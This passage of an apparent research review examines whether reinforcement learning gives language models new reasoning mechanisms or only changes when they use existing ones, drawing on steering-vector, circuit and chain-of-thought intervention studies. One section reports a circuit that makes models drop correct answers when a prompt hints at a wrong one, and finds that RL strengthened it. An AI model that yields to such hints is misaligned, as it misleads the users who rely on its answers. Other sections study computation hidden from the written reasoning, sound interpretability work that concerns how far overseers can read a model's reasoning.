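Venhoff and colleagues used steering vectors and sparse autoencoders to test whether base models already have the reasoning behaviours of their trained versions. They studied nine pairs of base and trained models. Four of the trained models had learned by reinforcement learning alone. Four were distilled, meaning they were trained to imitate the solutions of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. The last, QwQ-32B, was trained both ways.

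The method has three stages:

1. Find the categories of behaviour. The trained model answers about 12,000 questions from many subjects. The researchers average its activations over each sentence and train a sparse autoencoder with a very small dictionary, of 5 to 15 features in the final versions. Another language model reads the sentences in which each feature is most active and names the category. Examples are "Algebraic Manipulation Steps", "Answer Declarations" and "Problem Decomposition".
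2. Learn a vector for each category. The base model reads the trained model's solutions, and the researchers mark every token at which it would have written something else. The autoencoder assigns each of these places to a category. Training then finds one vector per category that makes the base model more likely to write the trained model's token. A small network, trained at the same time, sets the strength of the vector at each place.
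3. Run the hybrid. Both models read the text so far and propose a next token. If they agree, the hybrid writes that token. If they disagree, the autoencoder picks a category from the trained model's activations, and the base model writes the token with that category's vector added.

One problem was to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| when ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for every x from 0 to 1. The base model alone got this wrong. The hybrid first got 1, wrote that this seemed too low, tried a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1, and got the correct answer, 17. It used a vector at about 12 percent of the tokens.

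The table shows accuracy in percent on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The last column shows the share of the gap between the base and trained models that the hybrid closed.

| Trained model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Trained | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 0.5B | Reinforcement learning | 27.3 | 36.2 | 36.6 | 95% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 83% |
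| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | Reinforcement learning | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 | 50% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | Imitation | 66.5 | 68.1 | 93.4 | 6% |
| R1-Distill 8B | Imitation | 32.3 | 33.1 | 94.0 | 1% |
| R1-Distill 14B | Imitation | 63.4 | 69.5 | 97.0 | 18% |
| R1-Distill 32B | Imitation | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14% |

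On three sets of math problems, the hybrids recovered about 76 percent of the gain from reinforcement learning, but only 11 percent of the gain from imitating a teacher. The 11 percent seems to include QwQ-32B, since the four distilled models alone average about 8.5 percent. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while imitation also changes the mechanisms.

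Their control experiments support the claim about timing. On two of the pairs trained by reinforcement learning, the full hybrid recovered about 77 percent of the gain. When it used the same vectors but chose the category at random, it recovered only 20 to 28 percent. Random vectors made the base model perform worse than it did with no vectors. The base model could evidently produce these behaviours, and much of the benefit came from producing the right one at the right place.

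### What the hybrid borrows from the trained model

In the hybrid, the trained model processes the text at every token, and its activations alone determine the category. The experiment therefore shows that these choices help the base model, but not how the trained model makes them or whether it needed new circuitry to do so.

Comparing the two models' tokens also gives the hybrid information. For the pairs trained by reinforcement learning, the hybrid used a vector at only 5 to 12 percent of tokens, and at the rest it wrote exactly the trained model's top choice. A disagreement shows that the base model is about to depart from what the trained model would do, possibly by making a mistake. Suppose the base model is about to write 54 for 7 × 8 and the trained model's top choice is 56. The hybrid detects the disagreement and adds the vector for calculation. If the base model already gave 56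 almost as much probability as 54, this push could be enough to change the answer. The hybrid would then have corrected an error of execution, though the result would look like better selection.

This may matter in practice, because calculation was among the most common categories. "Performing Calculations" accounted for 37 percent of the interventions on MATH500 for the 32-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning. When the researchers applied vectors at random positions instead of at disagreements, recovery fell below zero for the 1.5-billion-parameter pair and to 28 percent for the largest pair. Much of the hybrid's success thus depended on using the trained model to determine where to intervene. An experiment that skipped disagreements over the result of a calculation would show how much of the recovery comes from selection.

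The network that sets the strength may also help. For the 1.5-billion-parameter pair, its first layer alone has almost 800,000 weights, compared with at most 23,000 numbers in the vectors. The network can't set the direction, and its strengths were useless when the researchers randomized both the vectors and the categories. But strength could still matter a lot when the direction is right, and none of the controls replaced the strength with a constant.

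Part of the gain also remains unexplained. On MATH500 and a similar set of 1,000 problems, the hybrids for the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models recovered only 49 to 60 percent of the gain. The smallest models and easier word problems did much to raise the average to 76 percent. The unrecovered part could reflect new mechanisms, more accurate primitives, or just the crudeness of using a few fixed vectors.

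The contrast with distilled models is more convincing at 32 billion parameters than at 1.5 billion. Venhoff and colleagues reason that the two kinds of trained model perform about equally well, so the difference in recovery must come from the vectors. At 32 billion, the two models do perform about equally well and started from the same base model, so the contrast is convincing as a measurement. At 1.5 billion, the gaps to recover were also similar in size, but the trained models started from different base models and scored 93 and 59 percent on MATH500. That comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the training from the effect of the base model.

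Low recovery also doesn't necessarily mean that the mechanisms are new. In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained vectors to make a model imitate various teachers. The vectors worked well when the teacher was a version of the same model that had gone through reinforcement learning, and much worse with other teachers. When the teacher's outputs were close to the model's own, vectors did about as well as training all the weights, but they fell behind as the difference grew. A distilled model might therefore be hard to reproduce because it differs greatly from its base model, which could result from learning new mechanisms or from picking up a teacher's vocabulary and habits. Venhoff and colleagues also acknowledge that their method of finding vectors may be too limited for distilled models.

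The tasks and categories limit what we can conclude about composition from this result. All the test problems were mathematical, and the base model and hybrid got a plainer prompt than the trained model, which was told to reason step by step. The categories are also much broader than the primitives in the string experiments. For example, "Performing Calculations" doesn't specify which calculation or which numbers. So the study is good evidence that reinforcement learning changes when a model plans, calculates or checks, but it doesn't test whether the model uses an otherwise unchanged mechanism to choose function A over function B.

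### Training only one vector per layer

A more direct approach freezes all the original weights and lets reinforcement learning change only a set of steering vectors. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, added one trainable vector after every layer. The same vectors apply at every token, so no trained model is needed to decide when to use them. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 28 layers and uses vectors of 1,536 numbers, so training could change 43,008 numbers, equal to about 0.003 percent of the model's parameter count.

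The researchers compared this with reinforcement learning on all the weights. The table shows percent accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and on MATH500, after training on problems of the same kind.

| Model | GSM8K: before | Vectors only | All weights | MATH500: before | Vectors only | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6 | 73.8 | 78.9 | 1.5 | 51.4 | 44.5 |
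| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3 | 79.9 | 86.5 | 28.7 | 65.3 | 70.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 | 70.4 | 76.5 | 0.8 | 22.1 | 27.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 32.5 | 50.8 | 52.4 |

In these eight comparisons, the vectors recovered 80 to 116 percent of the gain from full training. Where they recovered less than 100 percent, small trainable additions to the weight matrices usually made up some or most of the difference.

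The lowest starting scores are misleading because a model earned a reward only if it put its final answer in a prescribed box. Venhoff and colleagues used a language model to grade the answers and measured the same Qwen2.5-1.5B at 52 percent on GSM8K before any reinforcement learning. Most of its rise from 0.6 to 78.9 percent therefore probably came from learning to present answers correctly and write more predictably. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found a similar pattern with a sparse autoencoder. The features that grew along with the reward mostly marked paragraph breaks, new lines, headings and the boundaries between steps. Accuracy rose sharply under strict grading but only modestly under lenient grading.

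Presentation can matter for composition. At a boundary between steps, the model has finished one result and has to choose what comes next, so a stronger tendency to write separate steps could help it combine skills. But learning to put an answer in a box gives little evidence about whether composition needs a new mechanism, and a study that counts it as reasoning will overstate how much reasoning a few vectors can elicit.

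In a follow-up, *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) tested two models on six sets of mathematics problems. Vectors raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 14.3 to 42.9 percent, while full training raised it to 43.8 percent. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, vectors raised the average from 11.7 to 25.8 percent, and full training raised it to 26.4 percent. The vectors therefore produced 97 and 96 percent of the gains from full training.

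These starting scores come from random sampling. When the models always took the most probable token instead, Qwen scored 24.8 percent and Llama 21.5 percent before reinforcement learning. For Llama, this change alone closed about two thirds of the gap. A large part of Llama's improvement from reinforcement learning may therefore have come from shifting probability toward tokens it already ranked as most likely. This would improve both selection and execution, because sampling fewer unlikely tokens reduces errors in both.

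### What the vectors do at different layers

To find out how the vectors worked, Sinii and colleagues also trained the vector at each layer alone. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training one vector at any of several middle layers brought the average to around 40 percent.

The last layer's vector was the easiest to understand because no later layer can process it, so it directly changes token probabilities. It mainly made the model begin its answer with "To", as in "To solve this problem". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt for the untrained model raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the vector. For Llama, the corresponding word was "Step", and the effect was weaker. A single word at the start can evidently lead a model to use a style of solution that it could already produce.

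The second-to-last layer's vector gave a larger gain. It acted mostly through the feed-forward units of the final layer and changed the attention patterns little. Besides "To", it favoured words that continue the work, such as "calculations", over words that conclude it, such as "solution". It also made new lines and comments in code more likely. This resembles a change in selection, because the model becomes less likely to finish too early.

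The vectors in the middle layers worked best and remain the hardest to explain. As a shift from an early layer passed through the network, it became almost perpendicular to the vectors that training had found for later layers, so the middle-layer vectors don't simply produce the later vectors' effects in advance. The researchers could describe what a vector does near the output, but most of the benefit came from layers whose vectors they couldn't explain this way.

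Vectors often worked in related models too. Vectors trained on the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B improved the instruction-tuned version 94 percent as much as vectors trained on the instruction-tuned version itself. Other transfers were much weaker, and one made the receiving model worse. Successful transfer suggests that the vectors act on mechanisms both models inherited from the same pretraining, since a vector that built a new mechanism from the details of one model would be unlikely to work in another.

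### Why a small change can have a large effect

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced the number of trained values much further. Using reinforcement learning to train only 13 numbers (26 bytes), they brought a Qwen2.5 model of about 8 billion parameters to 91 percent on GSM8K. Training on written solutions needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance.

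Twenty-six bytes can't hold the instructions for many new skills, so nearly all the knowledge behind those answers must have been in the model already. This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't have to write extensive new procedures into the weights. It is weaker evidence that the network's operations stay the same, because the number of trained values limits how much information training can add but doesn't limit how much the network's behavior can change.

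A single unit shows the difference. Suppose that it receives two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1, and switches on when

x + y + b > 1.5

The unit computes AND when b = 0, because it needs both inputs, and OR when b = 1, because either input is enough. Changing this one number changes the operation without changing any connection. A steering vector adds constants such as b to the activations, so in principle it could have this effect on many units at once.

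Sinii and colleagues interpret their 2025 results by assuming that a vector can only amplify features the network already has. If that is true, their results directly support the selection-only claim. But the AND-to-OR example shows that the assumption doesn't follow from the method. A prompt is a more extreme case, since it changes no weights and can still make a universal model run a program it has never run before.

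Cai and colleagues showed how a constant shift can have effects that depend on the text. They trained one fixed vector per layer, again by imitation, and recovered over 85 percent of the gain from reinforcement learning on most tasks. The tasks included mathematics, science questions, programming and following instructions. Single vectors worked well in the lower and middle layers but poorly near the output. Letting the strength of a vector near the output vary from token to token improved its performance, but adding the same number of parameters without this flexibility didn't help.

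A likely explanation is that the layers above an early vector can make its effect depend on the text, while a late vector has few layers above it. The model's existing layers would then provide most of the selection rule, and training would only have to adjust it. This fits the selection-only claim well. But the same layers could also turn a constant shift into more accurate arithmetic, and we can't tell from the vector's size which happened.

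The direction of a vector doesn't identify a unique mechanism either. On a set of science questions, Cai and colleagues trained eight sets of vectors in turn, each perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The first set reached 67.5 percent accuracy and the eighth reached 62 percent. So vectors pointing in very different directions can produce similar behaviour in a model.

### Switching an old mode back on

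Evidence about mechanisms is stronger when researchers can trace a gain to something the original model already did. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) reports such a case in Qwen3 models, which have one mode for reasoning at length before answering and another for answering directly. Some researchers train such models in the direct mode and report that the models' reasoning improves. According to the paper, most of this gain comes from partly switching the long-reasoning mode back on.

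As accuracy rose, the answers became longer and more reflective, and the activations moved towards those of the thinking mode. Exaggerating the weight changes from training brought accuracy closer to that of the thinking mode, but never above it. In Qwen3-8B, restoring the original model's activation values along a small set of directions related to thinking removed most of the accuracy gain. Putting the trained model's values along the same directions into the original model transferred a considerable part of the gain.

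Because the experiment exchanged activations in both directions, it is one of the clearest demonstrations that reinforcement learning can work through an existing mechanism. However, the original model had an unusually convenient mechanism because its developers had already trained it to reason at length. Reinforcement learning may have to do more in a model that has no comparable mode to switch on.

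### Attention heads that become active after training

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Thinking Sparks!*, reporting that post-training leads to new, specialized attention heads that support reasoning.

One study compared circuits in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B before and after several kinds of further training. To build each circuit, the researchers estimated how much each connection between components affects the model's output, kept the 5,000 most important connections, and removed those below a threshold. They called an attention head "emergent" if it appeared in the trained model's circuit but not in the original's. On problems from the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the original circuit had 56 heads. Training on written solutions produced 34 emergent heads, while GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, produced 19 or 20, depending on the training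 problems.

New heads accumulated during training on written solutions and mostly stayed, whereas during GRPO heads came and went, and their number rose and fell with the reward. Park and colleagues describe GRPO as a search that tries out heads and drops those that don't help. They conclude that it mainly improves the use of existing pathways.

The researchers tested the importance of emergent heads by switching off groups of about 5 to 10 in two distilled models. The table gives accuracy in percent. The AMC is an easier competition than the AIME, and TriviaQA is a set of general-knowledge questions.

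| Heads switched off | 1.5B: AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC | 7B: AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 26.6 | 66.2 | 40.0 | 43.3 | 81.9 |
| Emergent heads | 26.6 | 16.6 | 59.0 | 53.3 | 46.6 | 78.3 |
| Heads only in the original's circuit | 30.0 | 23.3 | 53.0 | 53.3 | 43.3 | 83.1 |
| Heads for TriviaQA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 79.5 |

In the smaller model, switching off the emergent heads reduced accuracy, but on the AMC, switching off heads that supposedly belong only to the original circuit reduced it more. In the larger model, switching off the emergent heads improved the AIME 2024 score by 13 points. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth about 3 points and some of these differences could be noise. Either way, the results don't show that the larger model depends on its emergent heads.

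The method of ablation also matters. Replacing a head's output with zeros can put the network into a state that doesn't normally occur, which may itself hurt performance. When Park and colleagues replaced the outputs with their averages instead in a small trial, accuracy on the AMC fell from about 60 to about 50 percent whether they ablated emergent heads or original ones.

The researchers tested the heads that emerged under GRPO differently, by scaling their outputs up or down in the original model. Halving the outputs of one group reduced accuracy on AIME 2024 from 13.3 to 3.3 percent, but raised it from 56 to 63 percent on a broader set of competition problems. Since weakening the heads changed what the original model did, they must already have been doing something before GRPO, which is evidence against the idea that they are new. They seem instead to have become more important for a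 particular kind of text.

Whether a head counts as emergent also depends on the threshold the researchers set for including a connection in the circuit. A slight increase can bring a connection above the threshold, so heads near it could appear and disappear during training without any change in what they do. The researchers also built the circuits from different texts, using the typical opening of an original model's answer for one and of a reasoning model's answer for the other. Some heads may therefore have appeared new because they respond to phrases like "Okay, so I have this problem", and they might have responded the same way in the original model if it had read them. The original model was already instruction-tuned, so the comparison doesn't show what pretraining alone had produced.

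### Tuning an existing circuit

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, October 2026) avoids several of these problems by following one circuit through successive stages of training. It examines why models abandon correct answers to multiple-choice questions when the prompt hints at a wrong one, for example with "I think the answer is B".

The researchers first looked for attention heads that cause a model to change its answer when given a hint. In three models, they replaced the outputs of eight heads with those heads' outputs on the same question without the hint. This restored 69 to 92 percent of the correct answers, while random groups of eight restored at most 8 percent. The same heads were largely responsible for the changed answers across four kinds of hint. When the researchers copied some of the base model's weights for these heads into a fully trained model, the trained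 model gave in to hints about as often as before, so the difference between the two models didn't lie in those weights.

The effect of reinforcement learning was easier to isolate, because two families of models, Tulu-3 and OLMo-2, have public checkpoints from just before and after that stage. Hints had a stronger effect after reinforcement learning in 12 of 13 comparisons. Gupta and colleagues then ran each Tulu-3-8B checkpoint with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers, changing nothing else, and did the same with OLMo-2-7B. For hints that suggest an answer, the swap moved each checkpoint 61 to 73 percent of the way to the other's behaviour.

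Most of the change came from routing, that is, from the attention patterns that determine which positions in the text a head draws information from. In OLMo-2-7B, exchanging only the queries, the part of attention that specifies what information each position should draw on, accounted for more than half of the change. Exchanges in random groups of other layers accounted for less than 30 percent. An earlier set of random groups in Tulu-3-8B had accounted for more and failed the standard the researchers had set in advance. Some of those groups included a layer with one of the important heads.

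This is good evidence for the mechanism premise in one case. Reinforcement learning made an existing circuit more influential, largely by changing where information came from. But the case differs from combining skills in text, because the model had to choose one letter, usually without writing any steps, and following a wrong hint isn't a primitive that helps it solve problems. Gupta and colleagues claim only that post-training did not build this circuit, and allow that it may have changed the heads in other ways.

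The layers they exchanged were also below the heads that attend to the suggested letter. In Tulu-3-8B, strengthening the attention of those heads alone reproduced none of the effect of reinforcement learning. A head can therefore remain part of a circuit while training changes the input it receives from earlier layers. The same could happen to the components that implement a primitive, so finding them in both models would not show that they still perform the same function. Researchers would also have to give them the same inputs and compare their outputs.

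## Do the written steps carry the computation, and does each remain a single known skill?

The components that carry out a primitive are hard to find, but it is easy to change what a model has written and see what it does next. Such experiments test the text premise, that intermediate results pass from one primitive to the next as written tokens. They also bear on the mechanism premise, because one written step may contain more than one operation.

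### Changing a written result

Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on long multiplication and on finding the path with the largest sum through a grid of numbers, then changed single results in its written steps. The model was nearly perfect when it wrote out the steps, but without them it began to struggle at multiplying two three-digit numbers and failed completely on larger ones.

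To multiply 8493 by 7, the model started with 3 × 7 = 21 and wrote the digit 1 and the carry 2. The researchers changed the carry to 4, deleted everything after it, and let the model continue. It got 59,471, the answer that follows from the false carry, instead of the correct 59,451. The model could have recomputed the carry from the question, but it used the one in the text.

Such edits worked less often in multiplication than in the grid task, mostly because the model took shortcuts. When one of the digits was 1, it tended to copy the other number and ignore the digits and carries it had just written, so changing a carry had no effect. The model may therefore use only some of the results it writes in a solution.

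The numbers mattered much more than the words around them. Models trained on chains without words such as "digit" and "carry" did about as well as models trained with them. Zhu and colleagues also replaced the written digits of each intermediate number with a single vector, and accuracy on multiplication hardly changed. The model needs some way to store the value and read it back, but it doesn't have to use ordinary text.

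### Erasing, cutting and shuffling

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested the whole chain at once by letting a model finish its reasoning, replacing the chain with something that doesn't depend on it, such as a repeated token, and making the model answer immediately. The main theorem shows that after such a replacement, no transformer, however it was trained, can be more accurate than the best TC0 circuit for the task. If a standard conjecture about TC0 holds, that limit is no better than guessing on long inputs for a version of the shuffled-cups problem with 60 possible arrangements.

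Small transformers trained to write the arrangement after each shuffle solved problems with up to 128 shuffles perfectly. Erasing these written steps cut accuracy to between 1.5 and 1.9 percent, about the 1.7 percent expected from guessing. Other copies that went through reinforcement learning with a reward for the final answer scored 71 to 80 percent with the steps and 1.4 to 1.9 percent without them.

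A drop in accuracy after the chain is erased shows that this model relied on its chain, but not that the task requires one. The researchers also tested a task equivalent to adding numbers modulo 60, which a TC0 circuit can do in a single pass. They expected Qwen3 models to stay accurate on this task without the chain, but accuracy fell to chance here too.

On ordinary mathematics problems from MATH500, erasing the chain lowered the scores of four open reasoning models by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13 and 33 percent. Qwen3-32B's score on the 2024 AIME fell by 82 points. The pattern was similar in 19 Qwen3 checkpoints the researchers had trained with GRPO. For example, a 14-billion-parameter model trained with a reward for correct answers scored 87 percent with its chain and 32 percent when filler replaced it.

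Other interventions are harder to interpret because they keep part of the chain. When He, Fan and colleagues kept the first 25, 50 or 75 percent of Qwen3-32B's chain on the AIME, it answered 13, 33 and 60 percent of the problems correctly. The kept part already stated the right answer in 16, 38 and 68 percent of cases, so the model was mostly reading off an answer it had already written. Shuffling the sentences of a chain changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points. The order may still have mattered while the model was reasoning, because once the chain is complete, the model only has to find the sentence that contains the answer.

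The table adapts their guide to such experiments and adds the editing test.

| Intervention | If the answer stays the same | If the answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Change one result | The model ignored the result, recomputed it or corrected it | The model used the written value, provided that the new answer is the one the edit implies |
| Replace the whole chain | The model can solve the problem without its chain | The model relied on the chain |
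| Cut off the end | The answer was already within reach | The model can't finish the remaining work at once, which leaves open whether the kept steps were useful |
| Shuffle the sentences | The answer can be read off without the order | Perhaps only that the model can't cope with scrambled text |

*CRoS* (2026) compares training rewards meant to make models depend more on their written reasoning. Models rewarded on a truncation test, for changing their answers when part of the chain was missing, learned to write chains of only about 316 to 350 tokens, compared with 1,890 under an ordinary reward for correct answers. They also put less useful information in them. The paper's explanation is that truncation tests don't separate how much the reasoning contributes from how much information the cut removes.

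### Steps that seem to do nothing

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, measured the effect of individual steps in eleven reasoning models. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, made the model answer right after it, and compared the probability of its original final answer with and without the change. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. If p(c, s) is the probability of the original answer, where c and s are 1 for intact and 0 for changed earlier steps and current step, then the score of a step is

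½ × (|p(1, 1) − p(1, 0)| + |p(0, 1) − p(0, 0)|)

The second difference is meant to catch steps that matter but are redundant, because an intact context can make up for an error in one of them. Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if its score is at most 0.005. On the MATH dataset, almost 60 percent of Qwen3.6-35B's steps met this threshold, as did about 35 percent of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30 percent of Nemotron3-Super-120B's.

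These percentages probably overstate how much of the reasoning has no effect on the answer. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model has to answer right after the second. It will probably fail whether the second result is right or wrong, so both probabilities are near zero and the step scores near zero, even if all the later steps depend on it. This would explain why later steps tended to score higher and why intermediate calculations made up most of the low-scoring steps.

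The researchers removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from a finished chain with little loss of accuracy. But this test has the same problem, because once the result of the tenth step is in the text, the final answer no longer needs the result of the second. Their training experiment is better evidence. They fine-tuned Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 of these shortened chains, so that it had to produce the later steps without the removed ones. It still solved 88 percent of the MATH problems, using an average of 488 tokens instead of 732. About a third of the text was evidently dispensable, although the model may have begun to do some of that work in its activations.

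Some of the dispensable text comes after the model has settled on an answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that a model's confidence in its final answer often jumps within a single step, well before the end of the chain, and that later steps leave it unchanged. Stopping there shortened chains by up to 55 percent with almost no effect on accuracy. Other text is redundant. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports experiments that deleted single steps, replaced them with filler or paraphrased them. Even without an important step, a model could often recover the answer from the others.

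None of this conflicts with the text premise, which requires only that the results a composition depends on pass through the text. But it means we can't count the primitives in a solution by counting its sentences.

### Tokens that only make room

Unlike a written "ab", a dot doesn't store a result that a reader could use. Strong models can still benefit from the extra position, as the earlier results with Gemini 3 Pro suggested.

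In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) studied how two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, use filler placed between the question and the answer. One task was to solve a short chain of equations, such as finding 3da − 79 when ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21. The intermediate values are 102, 81 and 243, and the answer is 164. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on such problems from 31 to 61 percent, and Kimi K2's from 18 to 36 percent. When the task was to add two recalled facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, the gains were only 3 and 8 points.

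The researchers converted the activations at the filler positions into token probabilities and found the intermediate values there. They then took pairs of similar equation problems and copied these activations from the first problem into the second. The first problem's answer rose from about the 236th most likely output to the 15th, and the model gave that answer in 6 percent of cases. The model therefore uses information at the filler positions, but that information is seldom enough to determine the answer.

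Filler and written steps also left different patterns in the activations. With filler, the intermediate values appeared in successive layers, in the same order as when DeepSeek V3 answered immediately, but spread over more positions. With written steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Brauer and colleagues base this on a visual comparison for one task, but it matches the theory that filler adds width to the computation but not depth.

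Filler can improve a model's score without prompting hidden work on the problem. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that, for Qwen3-235B, a list of animals helped much more than a list of Fibonacci numbers on a task about counting variables. In one setting, the benefit couldn't have come from computation specific to the question, so filler may sometimes help just by shifting the model's attention. A better score with filler is therefore weak evidence of latent composition unless researchers also find the intermediate results, as Brauer and colleagues did.

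A model can also write the filler itself. Kimi K2.5, which had been trained to reason, solved 29 percent of the equation problems when it answered directly. When told not to reason in words and shown examples, it often counted to 25 in its output before answering, and in those cases it solved 46 percent. So even text that a model generates itself can allow additional computation without recording any of it.

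### How reinforcement learning merged rewrites

Even if a model stores its results in text, it may do more than one thing in each written step. The string-rewriting experiment by Abdulsalam and colleagues is the clearest case because they could check every step against a known list of rules.

Their grammar has 20 letters. Each letter can expand into one to three strings of two to six letters, and no two expansions are the same, so every expansion can be reversed without ambiguity. They trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on long sequences of random single rewrites in both directions. In the second stage, they gave the model a word built from one letter by repeated expansion, and it had to shrink the word back to that letter. It earned a reward if its lines had the right format, each line continued from the last, and the final letter was correct. The reward did not depend on whether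 the rewrites followed the rules.

Shortening "bae" with the two primitive rewrites from the earlier example ("ae" to "c", then "bc" to "a") takes two lines. A macro rewrites "bae" to "a" in one line, so the intermediate result "bc" never appears.

The model also learned parallel rewrites, which apply separate rules to different parts of a word at the same time. If "dff" shrinks to "b" and "ae" to "c", then "dffae" can become "bc" in one line.

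Difficulty depended on how far the shortest solution by primitive rewrites exceeded the 256-token limit. At difficulty 1 the solution fits, at difficulty 2 it is one rewrite too long, at difficulty 3 it is two too long, and so on. The table shows the percentage of the 16 problems at each level that the model solved at least once before reinforcement learning.

| Attempts per problem | Difficulty 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
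|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 50 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 256 | 50 | 13 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,024 | 63 | 19 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Before reinforcement learning, about 16,000 attempts at each of the two hardest levels produced no solution, so the model's average success rate there was probably below one in 5,000. Afterward, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. The training problems only went up to difficulty 3, so the model must have learned something from them that it could use on harder problems.

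Early in training, successful solutions consisted mostly of primitive rewrites, and the model became better at these. Macros began to increase around iteration 5,000 and overtook primitive rewrites around iteration 12,500. Parallel rewrites came later. By the end, most of the macros the model used had already appeared at earlier checkpoints.

Rejection fine-tuning on the same problems improved faster at first but then levelled off, with the largest gap on the hardest problems. It too produced many rewrites that weren't in the rules, but most of them were invalid. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain the difference with a formula for how strongly GRPO pushes a feature of a solution, such as a particular rewrite, up or down:

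√(n(G − n)) × (k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n))

Here G is the number of answers to the same problem, n of which are correct, and k⁺ and k⁻ are the numbers of correct and incorrect answers that contain the feature. Suppose two of four answers are correct, and an invalid rewrite appears in one correct answer and both incorrect ones. The result is 2 × (0.5 − 1) = −1, so GRPO makes the rewrite rarer, while rejection fine-tuning would reinforce it. With unlimited samples, both methods would initially push in the same direction, so GRPO's advantage comes from how it uses small groups over many updates.

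Macros also appeared earlier and more often when the pretraining data contained long runs of shrinking rewrites. In a control experiment, the data contained as many shrinking rewrites but fewer in a row, and the model formed far fewer macros. Evidently the model needed practice in applying the rules one after another, as well as knowledge of the rules themselves.

### The same effect in a pretrained model

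Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, which had to simplify logical circuits. They replaced the gate names with arbitrary tokens, taught the model what each token does, and showed it how to eliminate one gate at a time. Then they trained it with GRPO, using a reward for the final answer and a limit of 128 tokens.

Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 39 of the 40 circuits that fit within the limit but hardly any of the longer ones, even with 1,024 attempts. Afterwards, with 16 attempts, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each of the four higher difficulty levels. All of these solutions contained at least one valid macro.

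The next table shows the macros the researchers examined. X and Y stand for any expressions, ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not", and ⊕ is true when exactly one of its inputs is true. Y ⊕ Y is therefore always false, and Y ⊕ ¬Y is always true.

| Merged step | Needed during reinforcement learning? | Correct uses on test circuits |
|---|---|---|
| X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X ∧ (Y ⊕ ¬Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
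| X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X ∧ Y) ∨ X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

### Memorized rule, latent composition or new mechanism?

The network could have memorized the macros in the string grammar as additional rules. There are only 20 letters, and "bae" to "a" has the same form as a primitive rewrite. The network could also have found the rule by luck, since replacing "bae" with a random letter has a 1 in 20 chance of being right, and the reward then reinforces correct guesses. Abdulsalam and colleagues acknowledge that the grammar can't rule this out.

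Memorizing strings can't explain the circuits, because the variable names changed with every problem. The model could have learned a general rule for each pattern, but it also used X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y) → X, which training never required. The simplest explanation is that it reduced Y ⊕ Y to false without writing this down, then applied what it had learned about "or" to the result. That would be latent composition of two known operations within one written step.

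Qwen3-4B never used absorption, the simplification in the last row of the table, even though it is a standard law of logic. This counts against another possible explanation, that the model learned such simplifications in pretraining and recalled them once it had learned what the gate tokens meant. Unlike the other three simplifications, absorption doesn't involve a part of the circuit that is always true or always false. The model seems to have learned to skip one kind of intermediate result rather than to find simplifications in general.

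It is less clear whether latent composition of this kind needs a new mechanism. In the two-hop experiments of Zhang and colleagues, a standard transformer had to learn a fact again in its upper layers before it could use that fact as the second step of a single pass. If merging two rewrites works the same way, reinforcement learning must have built a second copy of some rules, which would be a new mechanism for the primitives and would contradict the selection-only claim.

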